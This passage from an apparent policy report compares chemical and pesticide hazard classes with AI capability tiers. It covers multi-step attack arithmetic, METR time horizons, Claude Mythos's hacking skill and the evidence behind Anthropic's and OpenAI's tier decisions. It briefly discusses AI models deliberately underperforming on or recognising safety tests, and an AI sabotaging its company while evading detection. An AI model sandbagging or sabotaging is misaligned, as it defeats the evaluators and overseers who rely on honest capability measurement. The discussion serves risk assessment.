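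On this view, two bands make sense only if everything in the upper band is about equally dangerous, or if no dose is safe. Carcinogens do not meet the first condition, because the dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies by up to a billionfold, according to EU guidance that Doe and colleagues quote. With only two bands, a substance that causes tumours in tiny amounts gets the same treatment as one that does so only in huge amounts.

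The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Its groups are carcinogenic to humans, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic, and not classifiable. A weak carcinogen that scientists have studied in people for decades can therefore be in the top group, above a far more potent one for which there are only animal data. The GHS categories for carcinogens also depend mainly on the strength of the evidence.

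IARC replies, in a passage that Doe and colleagues reproduce, that its groups refer to strength of evidence "and not to the risk of cancer from particular exposures". In 2019 it renamed its programme to match, from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards". FAO gives a similar warning about the GHS cancer categories. Identifying a hazard is meant to be the first step, after which somebody else works out the doses and the number of people exposed.

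This is a good answer to the complaint that the groups rank carcinogens badly, but a weaker one to complaints about the laws built on such labels, because a law can skip the second step. Under EU rules, regulators cannot authorise a pesticide for any use once it counts as an endocrine disruptor, meaning that it harms health by interfering with hormones. Doe and colleagues point out that the scientific committee of the EU's food safety authority had recommended assessing the risk of these substances, as for most others. They add that when so much depends on a single classification, the assessment becomes something like a court case, with each side collecting evidence for the answer it already wants.

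They accept that two bands were reasonable in the early days, when nobody knew how most carcinogens worked or whether small doses were safe, but they object that the bands stayed the same as knowledge grew. The EU already has a finer scheme. An expert group based it on the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of the animals. A carcinogen counts as highly potent if that dose is below 1 mg/kg, medium if it is from 1 to 100, and low if it is above 100. But the EU uses this scheme only to set limits on how much of a carcinogen a product may contain, and has not changed the main classification.

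More potency bands would stop regulators from giving the same treatment to substances whose potency differs a millionfold, but they would still leave out exposure. They would also add boundaries at which a substance could be misclassified, and the animal tests generally gave more consistent results when repeated if there were fewer categories.

### What happened when Sri Lanka compared the classes with deaths?

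The repeat tests and the argument over carcinogens leave open whether people are more likely to die from substances in the higher bands. The best evidence on that comes from Sri Lanka, where pesticides were for years the most common means of suicide.

The WHO classifies pesticides mainly by their LD50 in rats, the dose that kills half of the animals. For solids taken by mouth, Class I covers an LD50 of up to 50 mg/kg, Class II ("moderately hazardous") covers 50 to 500, and Class III covers anything higher. In *Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides*, Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues (2010) followed 9,302 patients admitted to two rural hospitals in Sri Lanka between 2002 and 2008 after deliberately poisoning themselves with a single pesticide. About one in ten died. Sri Lanka had already banned Class I pesticides from farming, so most of the products were in Class II or a less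 hazardous class.

The classes do fairly well on the ordering test. Summed by class, the study's figures give death rates of about 15 percent for Class II, 6 percent for Class III and 2 percent for products that the WHO rates as even less hazardous. The main exception is Class I, where only 2 percent of 519 patients died. More than nine in ten of those patients had taken the same product, so their death rate is weak evidence about the class as a whole. In an Indian study that Dawson and colleagues cite, death rates for Class I products ranged from 17 to 60 percent, and no Class II product had a rate in that range.

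The classes did less well at singling out the products involved in the most deaths. Class II accounted for 84 percent of the deaths in which doctors knew the product, but also for 56 percent of the patients. Within the class, death rates ranged from zero to more than 40 percent, and products with similar LD50s in rats had very different death rates in people. Three Class II ("moderately hazardous") products were involved in 18 percent of all admissions and 47 percent of deaths. A regulator who looked only at the class could not have told these three apart from the rest of Class II.

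Part of the explanation is that rats break down some pesticides more easily than people do, and that rats in a toxicity test get no medical treatment, whereas most of these patients did. The other part is that the authorities designed the rules around accidents, such as a farm worker splashing a product on the skin, while most of the serious harm was deliberate. The two kinds of exposure overlap, but a class meant for accidental exposure had become the main guide to deliberate exposure.

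Sri Lanka first regulated pesticides by hazard class, withdrawing all those in Class I by 1995. It banned one from Class II in 1998. *Prospective policy analysis*, a study of how research shaped the country's policy, reports that the national suicide rate fell from about 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, then the highest in the world, to 24 in 2005. The government also adopted a prevention strategy, changed the law and improved treatment in those years, so the bans may not account for the whole decline.

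The government based its next round of restrictions on the hospital data. From 2008 to 2011, it phased out the three Class II products linked to so many deaths. Dawson and colleagues had estimated that this would cut the death rate among poisoned patients by 33 to 65 percent, depending on what people used instead. In *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024) examined 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten hospitals and found that the death rate among those who had taken pesticides fell by 67 percent.

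Any shift to other methods offset only a small part of the fall in pesticide suicides. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* used national police records and found that suicides by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* quotes an estimate that the overall suicide rate had fallen by 70 percent since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mostly because of pesticide regulation.

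Between 2013 and 2016 the government introduced a third round of restrictions, on four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Noghrehchi and colleagues found no drop in self-poisonings afterwards. The death rate among pesticide patients rose, possibly because some people took more toxic products instead, though it stayed below its level before the earlier bans. This kind of study cannot prove that people switched products, but the results suggest that the earlier fall came from removing particular products rather than from restricting pesticides in general.

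The crude classes were useful for choosing which products to remove first when nobody had good data on people, and deaths fell sharply when that group was banned. They could not identify the second group, because the rat tests had put those products in the same class as far less lethal ones. The WHO's rules allow it to reclassify a product when the danger to people differs from what the LD50 suggests. Dawson and colleagues proposed keeping a pesticide in Class II only if fewer than 10 percent of patients, or perhaps 15 percent, die with cheap and widely available treatment. Miller and Bhalla (2010), in *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, also called for reclassification. Years later, *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, based on 18 years of hospital records, raised new concerns about four products that again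 looked only moderately hazardous in animals.

### Does it help to add how people use the substance?

Factories and workshops have tried a more direct remedy, called control banding. It combines a substance's hazard band with how much of the substance people use and how easily it gets into the air. The best-known version is COSHH Essentials, which the British Health and Safety Executive designed for owners of small businesses. Many of them needed a simple method. In a survey of 1,000 British workplaces that used chemicals regularly or heavily, only half of the employers' representatives understood the term "occupational exposure limit".

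The owner first looks up the substance's standard risk phrases, which put it in a hazard band from A, the mildest, to E, for which the owner needs expert advice. The owner then enters the amount in use and how dusty a solid is or how readily a liquid evaporates. From these answers, the tool recommends one of four approaches: general ventilation, engineering controls such as an extractor hood, full containment, or a call to a specialist. A small quantity of pellets may therefore need only an open window, while tonnes of the same substance as a fine powder would need an enclosed machine.

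Each of bands A to D has a target range for the substance's concentration in workplace air. For dust from a band B substance, the range is 0.1 to 1 milligram per cubic metre. The owner never sees this target, so an owner who installs the recommended equipment cannot tell whether it has worked.

Jones and Nicas (2005), in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, tested the scheme against old air samples from American workplaces where people cleaned metal parts with solvent vapour or filled bags with powder. Among samples taken with some form of control in place, 78 percent of those from degreasing and 48 percent of those from bag filling exceeded the top of the target range. The opposite error was also common. Among degreasing samples taken without the extra controls, 61 percent met the target, although the scheme would have called for the owner to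 install equipment.

The 78 percent figure overstates the scheme's failures, because some workplaces had not installed the control the scheme would have recommended, and some of the equipment may have worked badly. A companion paper, *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials* (Jones and Nicas, 2005), reports that even around degreasing tanks with the recommended type of control, the air exceeded the target in 34 of 62 samples, or 55 percent. The share was 79 percent for tanks with extraction at the rim, but only 17 percent for fully enclosed ones.

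Other tests have had better results. German measurements from 2003, which Jones and Nicas describe, mostly met the targets. In the worst situations, such as handling small amounts of solvent with only general ventilation, between 5 and 22 percent of samples were too high. *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials* (2009), a study of a small printing plant, put the chance of exceeding exposure limits under the recommended controls below 5 percent. *Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed*, a 2025 paper on drug manufacturing, says the tool typically overestimates exposure. Zalk (2008) reviewed the earlier research, found both favourable and unfavourable results, and noted that the scheme worked better for dusts than for vapours.

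Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of exposure limits. Only 12 percent of the American samples exceeded legal limits, but most of the limits for the degreasing solvents were about 40 years old. The samples were also not random, because inspectors chose days that suited them, often days of high production. Both problems make it hard to say how often control banding fails across industry. It clearly fails often enough in some jobs that an owner should measure the air afterwards, as Jones and Nicas recommended.

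They also found that the official database had risk phrases for only 4 of the 19 bag-filling substances. If the owner enters no phrase, COSHH Essentials puts the substance in band A. Workers can therefore get the same protection from an untested substance as from one that tests have shown to be mild.

### What carries over to AI?

People can easily mistake a label based on uncertainty for a measure of danger, with AI as with carcinogens. While OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a Critical label would have described the state of the evidence, much as "possibly carcinogenic" does. Acting on that uncertainty was reasonable, but using such a label to compare Astra's danger with that of another company's model would have been the mistake IARC warns about.

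The missing risk phrases also have a close parallel in AI tiers. If a developer has not tested a model for a dangerous ability, the model stays in the bottom tier by default, alongside models that have passed thorough tests. A regulator who cannot tell the two apart will mistake a lack of testing for evidence of safety. Recording "not assessed" as a separate result would be a simple way to avoid this.

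The pesticide classes were a poor guide to deliberate harm partly because they were designed with accidents in mind. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested how a model behaves with ordinary users and assumed the results held for someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. But the difference between accidental and deliberate harm is probably larger for AI, because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying new requests until one works, and can share the method with others.

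The analogy is weakest in what the test measures. Rat studies disagree about a substance's LD50, but the substance stays the same, so more studies should bring toxicologists closer to the right figure. After an AI model is tested, however, its developer can train it further or connect it to tools that search the web and run programs, and anyone who has downloaded it can strip out its refusals. A second test may then give a different result because the model really has become more dangerous. An AI model might also deliberately underperform on a safety test, which a chemical cannot do.

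Chemical regulators have rules for mixtures. Under the GHS, a company can test the mixture as a whole or, failing that, estimate its acute toxicity from its ingredients with a set formula. An AI product also combines several parts: a model, its tools, its instructions and its safeguards. No accepted formula exists for adding up their effects, so a tier assigned to the model alone may not fit the product that people use.

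AI tiers would also be harder to correct in the way Sri Lanka corrected its pesticide classes. Doctors there saw hundreds of deaths and could usually name the product involved. Everyday AI incidents may be numerous enough for a similar correction if the reports identify the model, but there will hopefully never be any deaths against which to check a tier for mass-casualty weapons.

Withdrawing an AI model also differs from withdrawing a pesticide. Sri Lanka cut imports of the three pesticides by a third each year, and farmers could keep using what they had already bought. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone in a day. But nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so a regulator who learns from the harm that the model's tier was too low will be too late to withdraw it.

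## Does danger rise in steps or smoothly as AI becomes more capable?

A line between capability tiers is less arbitrary if danger jumps near it than if danger rises smoothly. If danger jumps, as the danger of driving does when a wet road freezes, models just below the line will be much safer than models just above it. If danger rises smoothly, companies can still draw a line, but models just on either side of it will be about equally dangerous, as poisons just on either side of the line between Categories 3 and 4 are about equally toxic.

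### Why small gains can add up to a large one

The main reason to expect a jump is that many serious harms require a long chain of tasks. Someone attacking a company's network may have to get in, steal passwords, move between machines and copy data out unnoticed. Suppose this takes 20 steps and a single failure ruins the attack. An AI system that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time has a 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, chance of completing the attack. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. A gain of nine percentage points per step makes the attack almost seven times as likely to succeed.

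Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) inverted this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how long a task a model can finish. A model that succeeds at each step with probability *p* has a 50 percent chance of completing about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps without a mistake.

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
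| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The rise in success on multi-step tasks is less sudden than it looks. To go from 10 to 90 percent success on a chain of 20 steps, a model must cut its failure rate per step from about 11 percent to about 0.5 percent, roughly twentyfold. A chain of 200 steps requires lower failure rates, but the cut is still about twentyfold. Whether success jumps therefore depends on how quickly the failure rate per step falls.

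The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot retry. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by having them look up numbers in a short list and keep a running total, which takes almost no knowledge or planning. Even the best model in their main experiment, which almost never got the first step wrong, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and the best of them in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

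Success at different steps can also be linked, because some targets are harder than others at every step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simple risk models often miss such dependence. Suppose a model succeeds at 99 percent of steps against half its targets and 81 percent against the other half. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance of completing a 20-step attack on a random target is 42 percent, compared with 12 percent if the model succeeded at 90 percent of steps against every target.

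Retries make an even bigger difference. If a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time can notice each failure and try that step once more, its success rate per step rises to 99 percent, and its chance of completing the chain rises from 12 to 82 percent. Models then become dangerous at a lower level of capability. Retrying takes little effort against software that nobody is watching, but each retry in a laboratory may take weeks of work. Retrying may be impossible once a failure has alerted the defenders.

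The AI must also improve success on most of the steps. If it raises success from 90 to 99 percent on only five of the 20 steps, the chance of completing the chain rises from 12 to 20 percent. This matters for biological weapons because a model may give excellent advice while a person still has to do the laboratory work.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers have also debated whether abilities in general appear suddenly or smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived that way, a developer might get no warning.

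Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. When they gave models credit for adding two four-digit numbers only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted the wrong digits instead, the same answers showed steady improvement. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Some small models had also scored zero only because the tests had too few questions to detect their rare successes.

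Their explanation relies on the same arithmetic as the 20-step attack, with digits in place of steps. An attack that fails at its nineteenth step may do little damage, so all-or-nothing scoring suits that kind of harm. The explanation therefore doesn't show that danger rises smoothly. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compared the problem to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

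A developer who measures the steady improvement at each step can still estimate in advance when the whole chain will start to work. Barak doubted that this would always be possible, since people often can't break a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it. Changing the scoring does not remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which jumps remained, including one kind of arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports tipping points under continuous scoring.

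### What do newer measures show?

The best-known continuous measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research group that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes on tasks that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating success to task length. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, exponential growth fitted the results much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity.

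METR (2026) estimated that the length of task a model can finish doubled about every 196 days over the whole period and about every 131 days since 2023. In the simple model above, each doubling halves the failure rate per step. Going from 10 to 90 percent success requires a twentyfold cut in that rate, which would take a little over four doublings, or about a year and a half at the faster pace. That is quick, but slow enough for several generations of models to appear.

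Performance on individual tasks changes more sharply than this average. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. One new model could therefore make a particular attack possible quite suddenly, even while the average rose smoothly.

The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

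Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have published curves showing their models' loss falling over time. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A smooth fall in loss therefore does not rule out a jump in hacking skill.

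Progress also differs from skill to skill. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra the highest overall score on an index of AI capability, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Astra trails 164 to 167.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale guarantees that each extra point means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, nobody can establish that a new model was a "big leap" or a "small increment". Judging tiers requires a scale of harm, which none of these measures provides.

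### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In June Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treated finding software flaws and building working attacks, known as exploits, as separate skills.

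Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into one index of exploit skill. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

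The index has some weaknesses. Some benchmarks score a single attempt, while others count a success if any of eight or sixteen attempts works. For one test, Epoch AI had to estimate how many of the flaws anyone could exploit in the required way, though it found the exact figure made little difference. Measuring the gap in months avoids having to interpret an index point, but still assumes the earlier trend was a straight line and would have continued.

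*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports "continued improvement" on separate hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. This pattern is consistent with small gains in reliability at each step compounding over a long attack.

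The gain in finding flaws was much less clear, because every public test was already too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the increase may have come from people searching more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that people had already scanned with other AI tools. By contrast, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

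A seven-month lead means exploit skill expected in November arrived in April. That could easily catch a regulator unprepared, but it isn't strong evidence of a break in the trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes another notable jump in February, with Claude Opus 4.6. Two jumps within about two months look more like a steep climb than a single step. Developers also release models months apart, so even smooth progress looks like a series of jumps to the public. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend but that cyber capabilities had nonetheless reached a dangerous level. Both can be true if steady progress reaches the point where long attacks start to work.

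### Why a jump in skill need not be a jump in harm

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each successful attack does. A better model may raise the chance of success, but defences limit how much. Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Attackers also need a reason to use the model's new skills, and criminals who already make money from stolen passwords may have little use for difficult exploits.

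Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first, so a surge in recorded flaws may partly reflect repairs. They still have to install the fixes in time. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 40 days to turn the published flaw into a working attack. The fix is in place before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 20 days, the company is exposed for ten days. For that company, danger begins abruptly once attackers need less than 30 days. But some companies install fixes within a day and others take a year, so total damage rises gradually as attackers get faster and more companies are exposed.

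Harm can also jump when capability does not, for example on the day a developer opens a restricted model to the public.

### Which harms could rise in steps?

A step in danger is most plausible when an AI system must complete a long chain of actions against one target and cannot easily retry. An attack on a well-defended power grid could fit that description. So could sabotage by an AI system inside a company, if the system had to escape notice many times in a row and staff would shut it down the first time they caught it.

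Making a biological weapon also involves a long chain of tasks in which failures set the work back, but a model may help with only some of those tasks. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to set a numerical threshold. The danger may rise in a step, but nobody yet knows at what level of capability.

Automated AI research could also produce something like a step, because better AI can speed up the work that produces the next improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of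 the evidence METR had found most informative. In separate tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Acceleration could be dangerous even without a sudden jump, because if each improvement shortens the wait for the next, a regulator who checks every six months could miss most of the change.

Harm from fraud, bad advice and biased decisions is much less likely to rise in steps. Each case usually takes few actions, scammers can easily try again after a failure, and victims differ widely in how vulnerable they are. If a scam message works on 1.1 percent of people instead of 1 percent, the scammer gets about 10 percent more victims. When the harm comes from a model's mistakes, a more capable model may even cause less harm per use. There is no natural place to draw a capability line for these harms, and a regulator who draws one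 should expect similar models on either side of it to cause similar harm.

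## How reliably can a model be put in the right tier?

If models just above and just below a threshold are similar, a small testing error can put one of them in the wrong tier. Toxicologists know roughly how often chemicals are misclassified this way, because laboratories have repeated the same rat tests thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models. A developer usually classifies each model once, using its own methods, and outsiders rarely repeat the full assessment. The best evidence is what companies have published about their hardest classification decisions, especially those about Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra.

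### From test scores to a decision

Companies won't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so testers use proxies, such as exam questions about viruses, written plans that experts mark, or laboratory work with harmless organisms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams test several versions of the model from different points in its training, including some without safety training, and count the highest score from any version. They write a report, and a separate team looks for faults in it before the final decision on the model's tier.

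Some tests have two cut-offs. On a set of tasks about obtaining and making a virus, Anthropic treats a score below 0.5 as evidence that a model does not need ASL-3 safeguards and a score above 0.8 as evidence that it does. Scores in between call for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the influenza task, just under the upper cut-off, although two older Claude models had scored about 0.85 and 0.89. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model yet, so the lower score was probably noise. The score didn't affect the tier, because these cut-offs are only a guide.

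### Where errors enter

Most quick tests are informative only when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one, but a model that can answer them may still give poor practical help. Opus 4.6 does well on tests like these, so they cannot rule out that it is dangerous. It scored 48 percent on a virology exam on which human experts average 22 percent, and it solved nearly all of a standard set of hacking challenges when allowed 30 attempts at each.

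Testers may also fail to measure a model's full abilities, which makes it look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small. The choice of tools made a large difference when Opus 4.6 was tested on speeding up a piece of AI software. The model made the software 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold gain and about 40 for a 300-fold gain, so the model did about a day of expert work with the standard tools and more than a week's with the experimental set.

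A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming, and repeated some tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Neither check can prove that a model did its best. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. It thought the risk from this was small because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but warned that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

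Time pressure affects the slowest tests most. Anthropic ran its trials with human experts on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 and relied on automated tests to show that the final version was similar. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those who had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so we can't tell whether the extra errors came from a less helpful model or from having less time.

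### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said its policy required the stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It could show this for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, which it kept under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

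One piece of evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the average scores as 25 percent with the internet alone, 42 percent with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with Opus 4. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the internet-only average, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

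At face value, that put Opus 4 below the line, which corresponds to a score of 70 percent (2.8 × 25). But Opus 4's score had a margin of 13 points either way, or 50 to 76 percent, so even if the internet group's score was exactly right, the trial could not show which side of the line Opus 4 was on. Sonnet 4's range, 31 to 53 percent, was well below it. Every plan from the Opus 4 group contained at least one critical failure, which suggests that even a score above the line might not have meant a workable plan.

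Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 provisionally and said it might remove them if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It was now applying the safeguards to every model with general capabilities at least equal to Opus 4's, and it reserved the planning trial for weaker models that might not need them. The Risk Report therefore uses Opus 4's result in place of one for Opus 4.6.

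### The "zone of ambiguity" and the laboratory trial

In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but it called those results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

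Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025, partly with money from the Frontier Model Forum. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

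For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

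Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 percent). These are too few successes to show a difference between the groups. People succeeded most often at growing cells, which 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group managed, but that gap could still be chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

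The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The result casts doubt on the cheaper tests. Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold in the planning trial, while a set of models that included it gave an estimated 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also reports that AI substantially helped novices with biology problems on a computer. Novices at a bench may not notice when a model is wrong, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more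 helpful than any single AI model.

The laboratory trial may also have understated the danger. Two in five people in the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. On the other hand, an attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, none of which the trial required.

Even a precise trial result would not translate directly into a level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

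Trials like this are also too slow to decide a model's tier before release. One of the people who ran this one, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models launched while it was under way. Companies typically release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing training. The same writer suggested running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. The trial cost $1.9 million, but finding people able to run it was a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal would work only for models that a company can still restrict after release, which excludes any that people have downloaded.

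### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic had even less evidence for placing models in a tier for AI research. Its threshold in early February 2026 was the ability to do the entire job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The company had built tests that any such model should pass. Opus 4.6 passed most of them but failed a few, including one that required writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. On one set of small research projects, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the designer had chosen to represent an entry-level researcher.

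Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether three months of work on the surrounding tools would probably be enough for Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final count of positive answers as zero out of 16.

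METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent. The heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

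METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Evidence from public use can confirm a model's tier, but it arrives too late to help a company choose the tier before release.

Anthropic called its own position a "gray zone". It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published the sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required. Later that month it replaced the threshold with one for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the Risk Report published under the new policy, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be "far from" full automation. Its evidence was largely the same, but it was now comparing the model with whole teams instead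 of one junior employee.

### Astra: from doubt to a finding in 25 days

OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra much faster. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier for cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that tier.

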